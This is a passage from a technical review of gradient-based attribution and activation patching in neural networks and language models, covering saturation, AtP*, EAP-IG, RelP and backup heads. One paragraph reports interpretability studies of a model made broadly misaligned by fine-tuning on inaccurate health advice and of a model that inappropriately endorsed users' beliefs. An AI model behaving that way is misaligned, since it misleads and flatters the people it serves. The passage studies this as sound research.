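| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |

IG removed the saturation failure almost completely, but whether it credited redundant copies depended on how the network combined them. The Shapley estimates were good on both versions, but they took so much computation that the researchers could calculate them for at most 100 molecules per motif.

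Most of IG's remaining errors on the OR version came from one motif, for which it ranked the atoms imperfectly in 173 of 1,137 molecules. In one of these, a carbon outside the motif outscored two atoms inside it. That carbon is one of four attached to a nitrogen atom, and the network counts them with a unit whose value at position α on IG's path is ReLU(4α³ − 3). The unit switches on at about α = 0.91, but its signal must also pass the thresholds of later layers. From about α = 0.96, slightly increasing the outside carbon's input raises the output, and this effect peaks near α = 0.98. Yet removing that carbon doesn't change the output, because another part of the network handles nitrogen atoms with three carbons, so occlusion would correctly score it zero.

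Matuszek and colleagues made this weakness worse on purpose. They took a one-layer network on which IG had ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule and added layers that pass along the same signals but use neighbouring atoms to do so. The predictions on real molecules stayed the same, but IG spread credit to the neighbours, and only 7.6% of its rankings were perfect.

### From hand-built networks to trained ones

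The results do not hold for every hand-built network. Matuszek and colleagues built another from a standard type of layer to detect molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom). On this network, IG's mean AUROC fell to 0.708, the same as for gradient × input, and none of its 9,999 rankings was perfect. One reason is that the network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, which is identical to the baseline, so IG cannot assign it any credit. The plain gradient scored 0.788, but the researchers think its credit for oxygen was accidental.

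The WOMBAT paper says that its benchmark shows a failure can occur and helps explain why, but that how often it occurs in trained networks is an open question. The paper also advises against using WOMBAT to declare one method better than another. Hao is more pessimistic. The attribution methods did better on networks with counters than on networks that track states, but users of a trained network do not know which kind of computation it performs, so they cannot tell whether a method suits it.

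Khakzar and colleagues used a trained network, so this objection does not apply to their results. However, their inputs were generated patches on random noise, and methods might behave differently on photographs.

### A trained network and a known chaotic system

The forecasting study by Higgs and colleagues also uses a trained network, but here the known part is the system that it learned. The Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection, has three variables:

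dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The network predicts the state 0.25 time units ahead from the current state, and it accounts for 99.99% of the variation in test data. The equations also give the true slopes of the later state with respect to the current one. Higgs and colleagues put these slopes into the formulas for the gradient, gradient × input and IG to get three sets of reference scores that do not depend on the network.

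They compared seven methods with these references at 500 points. When a method and a reference belonged to the same family, the sizes of their scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99, except for one version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. When the families differed, the correlations were only 0.19 to 0.33. Gradient × input would therefore look wrong when compared with a reference for IG, even if it had correctly computed what it was designed to measure.

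This study does not directly test saturation or importance isolation. The variables interact through the products xz and xy, but each reference divides their joint effects by the same rule as the method it is compared with, so if IG divides an interaction badly, its reference does too. A close match shows that the network has learned the right slopes, but it doesn't show that the attribution rule is good.

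The network had not learned the right slopes everywhere. The scores agreed least with their references in the stable regions of the system, where the forecasts were most accurate. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if its slopes are wrong. An odd score may therefore correctly describe a network that predicts very well but has learned the wrong relationship. Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case, because its equations are known exactly, and say it is still untested whether operational forecasting models also make accurate forecasts with wrong slopes.

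## Saturated attention in language models

Researchers also use gradients to score the internal components of language models, such as attention heads and neurons. They can check any single component's score by changing that component's activation and rerunning the rest of the model. This check exposes saturation in ordinary trained models, without hand-set weights or generated images.

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers and update these lists layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLPs, which are ordinary layers of neurons, process one token at a time. For each token, a head computes three short lists called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives a score sⱼ for each token j. The softmax turns these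 scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

The head's output is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by wⱼ.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching compares two prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used a clean prompt that names the city Barcelona, which the model should complete with "Spain", and a corrupted prompt about Beijing and China. They run the model on the clean prompt but overwrite one component's activation n with its value n′ from the corrupted prompt. The component's effect is the resulting change in the loss L, which here is the negative log probability of "Spain":

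effect(n) = L(clean run with n replaced by n′) − L(clean run).

This is occlusion with a second prompt as the baseline. The replacement is at least a value the model really produces, unlike a grey square covering part of a photograph.

Activation patching takes one run per component. If each neuron at each token counts as a component, a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion of them. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects together:

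estimate(n) = (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n.

The method gets the activations from one forward pass on each prompt and all the gradients from one backward pass on the clean prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this is essentially gradient × input with a baseline, and that zero gradients mislead both methods.

### An attention weight that starts near 1

If a head chooses between only two tokens, the weight of the first depends only on the difference between their scores, d = s₁ − s₂:

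w₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

This is the sigmoid function, whose slope is w₁(1 − w₁). Suppose that d is 6 on the clean prompt and that patching the first token's key lowers it to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of 8 gives an estimated drop of 0.020. Patching moves most of the head's attention to the other token, but the estimate is more than 40 times too small.

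Patching in the opposite direction would hide the problem, because the slope at d = −2 is 0.105, which predicts a change of 0.840. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient.

### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues looked for this failure in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the ranking of components by attribution patching with the true ranking from activation patching. In the largest model, on the Barcelona prompt, attribution patching ranked many components with large effects far too low, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these changed an attention weight substantially, as expected if saturation was the cause.

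Their correction recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the model:

estimate = Σⱼ (wⱼ′ − wⱼ) · ∂L/∂wⱼ,

where wⱼ′ is the new weight. In the two-token example, this uses the true drop of 0.878. If the loss depends linearly on the attention weights, the estimate is exact.

Patching a query changes only one set of weights, but patching a key changes the weights for every later query. Recomputing all of these from scratch for each of T keys would take on the order of T³ operations. Changing one score leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged, and Kramár and colleagues use this to reduce the number of operations to the order of T². Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a patch divides the odds of the first by 6. Its odds fall from 1.5 to 0.25, so its new weight is 0.2. The other two keep their ratio of 3 to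 1 and share the remaining 0.8, becoming 0.6 and 0.2. Correcting all queries and keys this way takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

Attribution patching can also miss a component that is not saturated. A component may affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs, for example when later components compensate for a change in an earlier one. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, to −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

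Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then combines the absolute values of the estimates:

(1/(L − 1)) · Σₗ |estimate with layer l blocked|.

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives 0. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect in our example passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives 1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is 1.1/11 = 0.1.

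The result matches the true total only by coincidence, since in a model with 36 layers it would be 0.038. GradDrop mainly keeps such a component from dropping to the bottom of the ranking, and its scores are a poor guide to the size of an effect.

In the largest Pythia model, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that attribution patching had ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is a sign of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its low rank, it must have been between indirect routes.

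### Measured gains and remaining misses

The method with both corrections is called AtP*. To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. This count includes the forward passes used to work down each method's ranking and confirm every candidate by activation patching. Patching shows which candidates were ranked too high, but the user won't find a component that was ranked too low until they reach it in the ranking.

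Plain attribution patching already beat every alternative the researchers tried, such as patching random groups of components. Adding the two corrections together improved it significantly. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of the gain came from recomputing the softmax. The methods were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. The researchers measured how well the methods ranked components, not how accurately the methods estimated effect sizes, and they tested models from only one family.

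They also devised a check for important components that the ranking still misses. The check patches random subsets of the components outside the top of the ranking. For each component, it compares the average effect of subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any missed component, at a confidence level such as 99%.

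The check assumes that the effects of patched components are roughly additive. If every component enters a subset with probability p, interactions between pairs bias a component's estimate by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. With p = 0.01 and interactions that sum to 2, the bias is 0.02. A smaller p reduces the bias, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, so the check needs more runs.

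### Integrated gradients between two prompts

Hanna and colleagues apply integrated gradients (IG) to the related task of finding the circuit for a behaviour. A circuit is a small part of the model that can produce the behaviour without the rest. They score the connections between attention heads and MLPs. GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters, has 32,491 of these connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores a connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the slope of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input.

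Their method, EAP-IG, averages this slope over a straight line between the two prompts. The line runs between the prompts' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model. If e and e′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, the score of a connection from u to v is

(zᵤ′ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m,

where zᵤ and zᵤ′ are the outputs of u on the two prompts and zᵥ is the input of v. Each of the m points supplies the slopes for all connections, and the researchers use m = 5.

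Unlike IG on the inputs, EAP-IG does not guarantee completeness, because internal activations need not move in a straight line when the embeddings do. For example, if a component is a = x² and the output is F = a², moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. The slope of F with respect to a is 2x², which averages 2/3 along the line, so the component's score is 2/3.

Averaging also lets researchers measure a patch's effect on all the model's output probabilities, instead of on one answer's probability. They compare the probabilities before and after the patch using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). If a patch changes two probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.368. On the clean run, the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the divergence is 0, its lowest possible value. All its slopes there are also 0, so plain attribution patching would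 give every component a score of 0, even in a model with no saturation. On a blend of the two prompts, the output differs from the clean output, so the slopes are no longer zero. Researchers often judge finished circuits by the same divergence, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives as a further reason to use it for scoring.

### How faithful the circuits are

Hanna and colleagues test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt. They call the circuit faithful if the model still performs the task. A faithfulness of 1 means performance is unchanged, and 0 means it is no better than on the corrupted prompt.

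EAP-IG found clearly more faithful circuits than EAP on four of six tasks in GPT-2 small. The gap in faithfulness was about 0.1 for naming a later year and at least 0.2 for matching capitals to countries. In a third task, the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. On this task, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, partly because EAP missed an essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP.

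The other two tasks showed less benefit. In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person John gave something to. The model has to supply "Mary". When the researchers measured the effect on the two names' logits, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

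The reason EAP-IG works better than EAP is not obvious. Its scores correlated more strongly with those from activation patching, at above 0.8 on every task, but its errors in effect size were not consistently smaller, and it ranked the full list of connections less accurately. Its advantage was in roughly the top 50 connections, where it agreed better with activation patching.

Similarity to a known circuit is not enough to show that a method works. Researchers had previously found a circuit for IOI by hand, and the smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of that circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0.

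EAP-IG is still in use. For example, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses it to study why language models overstate their confidence, on the grounds that plain gradients can be unreliable under saturation. Like EAP, EAP-IG needs a corrupted prompt whose tokens line up with those of the clean prompt, which is hard to provide for free-form text.

### Integrated gradients on sparse features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) applies IG to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons. When no corrupted prompt is available, the method measures the effect of setting a feature to zero.

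Their version moves the internal activations, rather than the embeddings, along a straight line. In the example with a = x², this gives the correct score of 1. It needs a separate set of runs for each stage of the model, because activations at earlier stages affect those at later ones. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, a version of this method that scores connections found circuits about as faithful as those from EAP-IG.

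### Where to measure the slope

Hanna and colleagues also tried simply averaging the slopes on the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG did better than this on only one of the six tasks. The two-token head shows when such shortcuts work. In the table, one patch lowers the score difference from 6 to −2 and the other lowers it to −6, where the sigmoid is flat again:

| Slope used | Estimated drop, 6 to −2 | Estimated drop, 6 to −6 |
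|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt only | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Average of both prompts | 0.430 | 0.030 |
| Midpoint | 0.840 | 3.000 |
| IG with five points | 0.779 | 0.984 |
| True drop | 0.878 | 0.995 |

Averaging the two ends helps only if at least one of them is outside the flat regions. Hanna and colleagues suspect that activations on their clean and corrupted prompts are fairly close together, which would explain why a few points were enough. With so few points, their placement also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a formula that includes the corrupted end of the line instead of the clean end. With that formula, five points would give 0.943 for the first patch instead of 0.779.

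The midpoint does well on the first patch with a single slope, and Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, analyse its accuracy. If an activation changes by Δ and we expand the output F around the midpoint, the second-order terms at the two ends are equal and cancel in the difference:

F(end) − F(start) = F′(midpoint) · Δ + F‴(midpoint) · Δ³/24 + …

The error is therefore third order in Δ, whereas using the slope at the starting point usually gives a second-order error. The midpoint estimate is thus usually more accurate when Δ is small. For the patch from 6 to −6, however, the midpoint is the steepest part of the curve, and the estimate is three times too large.

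Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the midpoint estimate on the last internal state before the output. Replacing that whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, so they knew the true effect. The estimate's typical error ranged from 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. In thirteen models, they also compared it with the estimate from slopes at the starting point, using test sets that contained every prompt pair in both directions. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, and the midpoint error was about half as large.

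The theory predicts this ratio. For F = x³ between −1 and 1, the true change is 2. The slope is 3 at both ends and 0 at the midpoint. Multiplying each slope by the distance of 2 gives estimates of 6 and 0, with errors of +4 and −2. When a test set contains each pair in both directions, averaging the starting-point estimates is equivalent to averaging the slopes at the two ends. The midpoint slope should therefore give about half the error of that average, if the changes are small enough.

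The second-order error cancels only when a patch replaces the whole state. For F = x₁x₂ and a change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both slopes at the midpoint are 0.5, so the estimate for the whole change is 1, which is exactly right. The same slopes give x₁ an effect of 0.5, but changing only x₁ has no effect. The midpoint method splits a joint effect between components, as IG does, so its scores can differ from the results of patching one component at a time.

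### Correcting with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the slope on the clean prompt and add a second-order term. With Δ = n′ − n and H the matrix of second derivatives, the estimate becomes

Δ · ∂L/∂n + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

This takes one extra backward pass per component and doesn't require the full matrix H. In the two-token example, it raises the estimated drop only from 0.020 to 0.098, because a saturated sigmoid has a small second derivative as well as a small slope. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.920, much closer to the true 0.878. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced attribution patching's error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang estimate that running IG for each component would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on models of that size.

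Their method also flags unreliable estimates by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. A ratio near 1 or above means the error may be as large as the estimate. For the patch from 6 to −2, the ratio is about 4, so the method detects the failure even though a single correction does not fix it.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the parts of the network after the patched component, so corrections such as Kramár and colleagues' are incomplete. Across three model families, the second derivative of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own nonlinear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is good evidence against correcting an MLP neuron using its own curvature, but weaker evidence against the correction for queries and keys, which recomputes the softmax exactly. That correction still leaves any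 errors from later layers.

### Relevance patching

Layer normalisation, which rescales activations between the parts of a transformer, can cause a similar failure. Apart from subtracting the average, it divides a list of numbers by a measure of its length. Suppose it receives (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the output is the first number after rescaling:

F = a₁ / √(a₁² + a₂²).

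F falls from 1 to 0, but both its slopes at (1, 0) are zero, so attribution patching estimates a change of 0. If we treat the length as a constant 1, the slope for a₁ is 1 and the estimate is −1, which is exact because both lists have the same length. Kramár and colleagues relay Nanda's advice to hold the length constant, since clean and patched activations tend to have similar lengths but may point in different directions.

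*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of by a gradient. Like attribution patching, RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did better than attribution patching in seven other models, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. On sparse features in a small Pythia model, the circuits RelP found were about as faithful as those from IG with ten steps.

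RelP does not correct every kind of saturation. Many MLPs use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. RelP treats this factor as a constant, so its coefficient is the unit's output divided by its input, as in DeepLIFT with a zero baseline. The correct coefficient for a patch is the average slope between the clean and corrupted activations. If x changes from −2 to 1, GELU rises by 0.887. The gradient at −2 estimates a change of −0.256, and RelP estimates 0.068, which has the right sign but is far too small.

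RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so it passes no score back through the softmax to a query or key. In the two-token example, the patched key would score 0, even worse than the gradient's 0.020. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not score queries and keys separately, so their results do not show how RelP handles saturated attention. They found smaller gains for the outputs of attention layers and say that self-attention needs closer analysis.

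### Results from a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing such methods on the same models and tasks. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method ranks the parts of a model, and the researchers test circuits of many sizes taken from that ranking.

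The benchmark uses two measures. One averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, so higher is better. The other averages the distance between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. They can disagree because a circuit may outperform the full model by leaving out components that work against the correct answer. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 improves the first measure but counts as an error of 0.5 in the second. The first measure is therefore suited to finding components that help with a task, and the second to explaining everything the model does on it.

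Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep were the best at finding circuits. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) lists twelve results on the first measure for two versions of EAP-IG. Interpolating the embeddings scored higher than interpolating internal activations in ten of them, tied in one and scored lower in one. The embedding version's scores ranged from 0.98 to 3.20. Some of its circuits therefore performed well above the full model, which is a reason not to assume that a high-scoring circuit describes the model accurately.

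*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists EAP with corrupted prompts, which uses plain gradients, and EAP-IG on the embeddings as the benchmark's two best attribution methods. Saturation can therefore ruin the score of an individual query or key while a plain gradient still finds a good circuit of whole heads and MLPs.

### Where plain gradients suffice

Kramár and colleagues recommend different methods for different components:

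| What to score | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Neurons, averaged over many prompts | Plain attribution patching |
| Attention components, averaged over many prompts | Attribution patching with a recomputed softmax |
| Neurons or attention components on one prompt pair | Recomputed softmax and GradDrop |
| Whole layers | Activation patching, if affordable |

Neurons are easier to score because the researchers use their activations after the nonlinear function, so the function cannot distort the estimate. Many neurons also have small individual effects, which a linear estimate tends to capture well. Replacing a whole layer is a larger change and more likely to move the model beyond the range where the linear estimate is accurate.

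Plain gradients are also useful for making a shortlist. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used them at OpenAI to look for the causes of bad behaviour among the features of an SAE, which typically had 2 million. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations a, ā is their average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction, the score is

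−(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

This score estimates how much the loss on a given answer would rise if the feature returned to its average level. The researchers note that the estimate is poor on the plateau of a sigmoid, where integrated gradients or relevance propagation could improve it. They still used the plain version, averaging the scores over tokens and prompts to reduce noise.

In one study, researchers used a model that had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They compared 35 pairs of good and bad answers from the model and selected the 100 features whose scores differed most between good and bad answers. They then strengthened or weakened each feature and graded the model's new answers. More of these features changed the model's behaviour than among 100 features chosen by how much their activations differed between the misaligned model and a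 normal one. In a second study, on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately, the top feature was the same as in the first, and the researchers linked it to provocative and extreme language.

The follow-up experiments test each selected feature directly, which reduces the harm from scores that are too high. They do not reveal features that saturation kept off the list of 100. Plain gradients are therefore good enough for finding some causes of a behaviour, but claiming to have found all the important ones requires something like Kramár and colleagues' check on the components left out.

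## Language-model components that back each other up

Researchers judge attribution patching, and corrections to it such as AtP*, by how well these methods predict the results of activation patching. But activation patching changes one component at a time, so it can give a component a low score when another component takes over its function.

The best-known case comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model must complete a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out by hand which attention heads GPT-2 small uses for this task. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and steer attention away from it. Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

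The researchers measured performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. They then removed all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now copied the name. The researchers selected the eight heads with the most direct influence on the output after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally and two favoured "John".

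*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup, head 10.6, attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.29 in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. When the main name movers are removed, it adds 0.21.

### How much of the loss other components make up

Researchers measure this compensation by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit of the correct token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they remove the component and let the rest of the model respond. The two effects would be equal if the rest of the model didn't respond.

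In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the favoured token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

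Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect when the head is removed. For example, if removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated and the logit rose.

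Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the model's final internal state shorter, so normalisation divides everything else by a smaller number. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, and the head was the last component before the output, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

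Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write, so removing a head also removes the cancellation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible differed between prompts.

Self-repair also occurs outside GPT-2 and Chinchilla. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports it in the Pythia and OPT families, with a separate replication in Llama. In Pythia-410M, the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) one after another. The backup response grew, and the heads that normally suppress copied tokens almost stopped suppressing them. The experiments did not remove equally large contributions from each family, so they cannot show which family repairs itself most.

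*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is a fixed property of the intact model, which removing a component merely exposes, so "repair" may be the wrong word for some of it. Evidence from undisturbed runs fits this view. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. The correction grows with the previous layer's contribution. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Phi, so it cannot explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

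### Why exact patching still misjudges these heads

Suppose a main head contributes a, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 after removal. A backup head contributes b = 0.7(1 − a), and the output is F = a + b:

| Heads removed | a | b | F | Drop in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Main | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Activation patching gives the main head a score of 0.3 and the backup a score of 0, although removing both lowers the output by 1. Attribution patching and integrated gradients (IG) also score the main head 0.3, because the slope of F with respect to a, including the route through the backup, is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 everywhere. Nothing is saturated, and a more accurate gradient method would give the same score.

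The score of 0.3 matches the effect of removing the main head, but it poorly describes how the intact model produced its output, since the main head contributed everything there. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing it has little effect. They suggest that the more important components may be the ones that other components compensate for most.

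*FlyHack* (2026) shows the same limit in a visual model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain. The experimenters ranked 604 connections and measured how many of the top-ranked ones they needed to reproduce the model's responses to moving patterns, with all the others set to zero. They needed a median of 320, whether they ranked by IG or by the exact effect of removing each connection. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses plain gradients, they needed all 604. IG therefore corrected the error in the gradients, but even exact single-connection effects did not identify a small working circuit.

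Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit searches, because the goal there is only to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so the main head in the example would probably still be included at 0.3. The backup would be left out, and components near the cutoff could fall on either side of it.

### Corrupting one head or restoring one

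Noising, the usual form of activation patching, corrupts one activation in a clean run. Denoising restores one clean activation in a corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that the two can give opposite results.

Suppose two heads each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| How the heads combine | Effect of corrupting one head in the clean run | Effect of restoring one head in the corrupted run |
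|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 1 |
| AND: both are necessary | 1 | 0 |
| Additive: each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The OR row matches the two-input network, where removing one input changed nothing and adding one had the full effect. In the AND case, corrupting either head destroys the output, and restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted.

The slopes of the AND and OR functions discussed earlier match the table exactly. A user who computes gradients only on clean prompts will therefore miss both heads of an OR, and a user who computes them only on corrupted prompts will miss both heads of an AND.

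Using both directions roughly doubles the compute and finds both kinds of pair. It can still miss a backup that is inactive on the clean prompt, because denoising restores a component's clean activation. For example, the clean activation of head 10.6 contributes very little because the main name movers are already copying the name.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces these failures to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. Under this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Patching applies this test to a model's components.

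The simple counterfactual test counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. This test has trouble with overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the effect. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, the test implies that neither rock caused the break. The test would also miss two neurons that are each enough to push a later unit onto the flat part of its response curve.

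Backup heads are closer to a related case, preemption, in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In Mueller's account, the active cause also cancels the other's effect, as the name movers do with their backups. Preemption is easier to investigate because researchers can remove the components they have found and look for new ones. With simultaneous causes, they may have no first component to remove.

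Mueller argues that models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would systematically hide those kinds. This is a response to the view that missing a few components is acceptable if the search is fast. Mueller also notes that circuit searches usually apply a cutoff, which treats small effects as no effect. These searches can therefore miss a cause even if effects in neural networks are matters of degree and each cause leaves some trace.

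The second reply is still somewhat persuasive. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several causes produce one effect, their contributions usually add up, so each can be detected. The firmly established cases were backup heads and the Hydra effect, which both involve preemption.

To find more of the causes, Mueller recommends using varied data, switching off active components, and injecting high activations into inactive ones. Because injection does not depend on a backup's clean activation, it could reveal a dormant backup that ordinary denoising misses.

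### Removing components in sets

Testing every combination of components would show which ones back each other up, but this is impossible in practice. Even GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, has 10,296 pairs of heads, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

Wang and colleagues sampled such subsets to test whether their 26-head circuit was complete. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two. If the circuit lacked the backups, removing the name movers would severely impair the circuit but hardly affect the model. The circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they chose heads one at a time to maximize the gap between the circuit and the model, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. This showed that the circuit left out something important, even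 though it included eight backups.

Faithfulness, which compares the circuit with the model without removing further components, did not reveal the problem. A simpler circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the larger circuit that included them fell short by 0.46.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reduces the computation by removing the known heads first and then checking which others become important. Once one group is removed, testing the remaining heads one at a time takes at most 144 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small. This approach suits preemption but needs a group to start from. The paper also found that attention patterns alone distinguished the documented backups from control heads with an AUROC of 0.96, so a backup may be recognisable before any heads are removed.

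Small sets of connections that pass a test can also mislead. *FlyHack* replaced the connections outside the set with their average activity on the same stimulus, instead of zero, and a greedy search then found working sets in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of 4.5 connections. Only three of those sets contained any path from the model's light sensors to its output. The small sets appeared sufficient because the averages contained information about the stimulus.

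### Separating AND, OR and additive connections

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn the asymmetry between noising and denoising into a way of classifying connections. They find one circuit in each direction and compare them:

| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | Additive |

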